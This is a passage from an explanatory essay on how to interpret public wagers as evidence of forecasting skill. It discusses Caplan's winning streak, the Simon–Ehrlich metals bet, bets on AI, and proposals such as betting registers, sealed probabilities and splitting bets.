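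A long winning streak at even odds suggests that Caplan forecasts well, but also that the odds in his bets were badly calibrated, because the outcomes he backed had an implied chance of 50% and happened every time. In his bet with Pearlstein, for example, he got even odds on an outcome when betting-market prices implied it was about 90% likely.

The same streak would mean much less at other odds. Someone who repeatedly risks $20 to win $1 on events that have a 95% chance of happening loses five cents a bet on average, but has a 31% chance of winning her first 23 bets in a row. Interpreting Caplan's record therefore requires comparing the number of wins in his inventory with the sum of the probabilities that his odds implied.

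Caplan also chose his opponents and subjects. He looks for commentators who have made dramatic claims, and he usually bets that nothing dramatic will happen. This is a good way to win money from people who exaggerate, but the resulting record is weaker evidence of how well he can forecast a subject where dramatic things do happen. He now expects to lose the exam bet.

The record of an opponent who had lost 23 bets to Caplan would be just as informative as Caplan's own. But people who keep losing usually stop betting, or at least stop publicising their bets, so readers mostly hear about the long records of winners.

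### One bet replayed over a century

The result of a single wager can depend heavily on its starting date, as the most famous private wager about the future shows. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich and two of Ehrlich's colleagues that raw materials would become cheaper. Ehrlich's side chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bought $200 of each on paper. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more in 1990, after inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they cost less.

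All five metals became cheaper in real terms, and in October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. Many people took this as proof that human ingenuity would outpace population growth, but economists later found that Ehrlich would have won the same bet in more than 60% of the ten-year periods from 1900 to 2008.

The replay doesn't prove that Ehrlich had the better theory. A bet that began in 1950 shares nine of its ten years with one that began in 1951, so the century contains only about ten separate tests. Six wins out of ten would be unremarkable if each side had an even chance. The replay does show that Simon's win was far from inevitable, although he was right about the decade he bet on. Metal prices were high in 1980 after the shortages and inflation of the 1970s, so it was a good year to bet on a fall.

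The terms didn't state a probability either. Simon's payment depended on how far prices moved, so the bet favored neither side if real prices were expected to stay the same on average. An analyst couldn't include it in a test of calibration without inventing odds for it.

Nobody can replay a bet on AI in this way. MacAskill and Moll disagree about whether AI will break with the long history of economic growth, so earlier decades can't settle who had the better side of their bet. A win for Moll in 2034 could mean that explosive growth was never likely, or that it was a few years late.

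### Ways to collect better evidence

A register of wagers would stop bettors from forgetting their losses. One of deBoer's readers recalled that British gentlemen's clubs kept betting books, where members wrote down their wagers so that everyone could see who failed to pay. A modern version could also record offers that nobody accepted, so that an analyst could check whether they turn out differently from accepted bets.

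The most useful addition would be each bettor's own probability. Ruth and Tom could each seal a figure before they start to bargain, so that neither gains an advantage, and publish both figures once they have signed. An analyst could then compute Brier scores for Ruth's 60% and Tom's 10%, as for any other forecasts, and judge the bettors as well as the odds. Neither bettor would have a direct financial reason to be honest, but both would be risking their reputations.

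A register can't make the bets representative, because people would still bet mainly on subjects where they disagree and on claims that a judge can settle. An organiser could reduce this bias by choosing the questions first and then asking people to bet on them, much as the replication projects chose their findings. The AI Bookie partly did this with its five proposals, though its editors still had to find people willing to take sides.

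Splitting one large bet into many small ones would reduce the role of luck without changing the total at stake. Suppose Ruth, the better forecaster, has a 60% chance of winning each even-money bet against Tom. If they make a single bet, she loses 40% of the time. If they make 25 independent bets, she loses the majority only 15% of the time, and with 101 bets, about 2%.

DeBoer could have taken this approach by making 17 separate bets of about $300 each instead of one bet of $5,000. A collapse in the number of translators would then have cost him about $300, and the other 16 results would still have tested his main claim. At least one trader on Manifold preferred separate contracts for that reason. But the bets would still be correlated, and 17 sets of terms would take much longer to negotiate than one.

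Public markets on private bets can help assess the odds before the deadline. The early Metaculus forecast on Brundage's bet with Marcus was far below the probability that Brundage's odds implied, which suggested years before the result that his odds were too generous to Marcus. But the forecast came from a small crowd and could itself be wrong.

Such markets also provide some information when a bet is offered but declined. Alexander turned down deBoer's bet, but Manifold's market on its conditions is still due to resolve in 2029, when the traders' 61% forecast can be scored.
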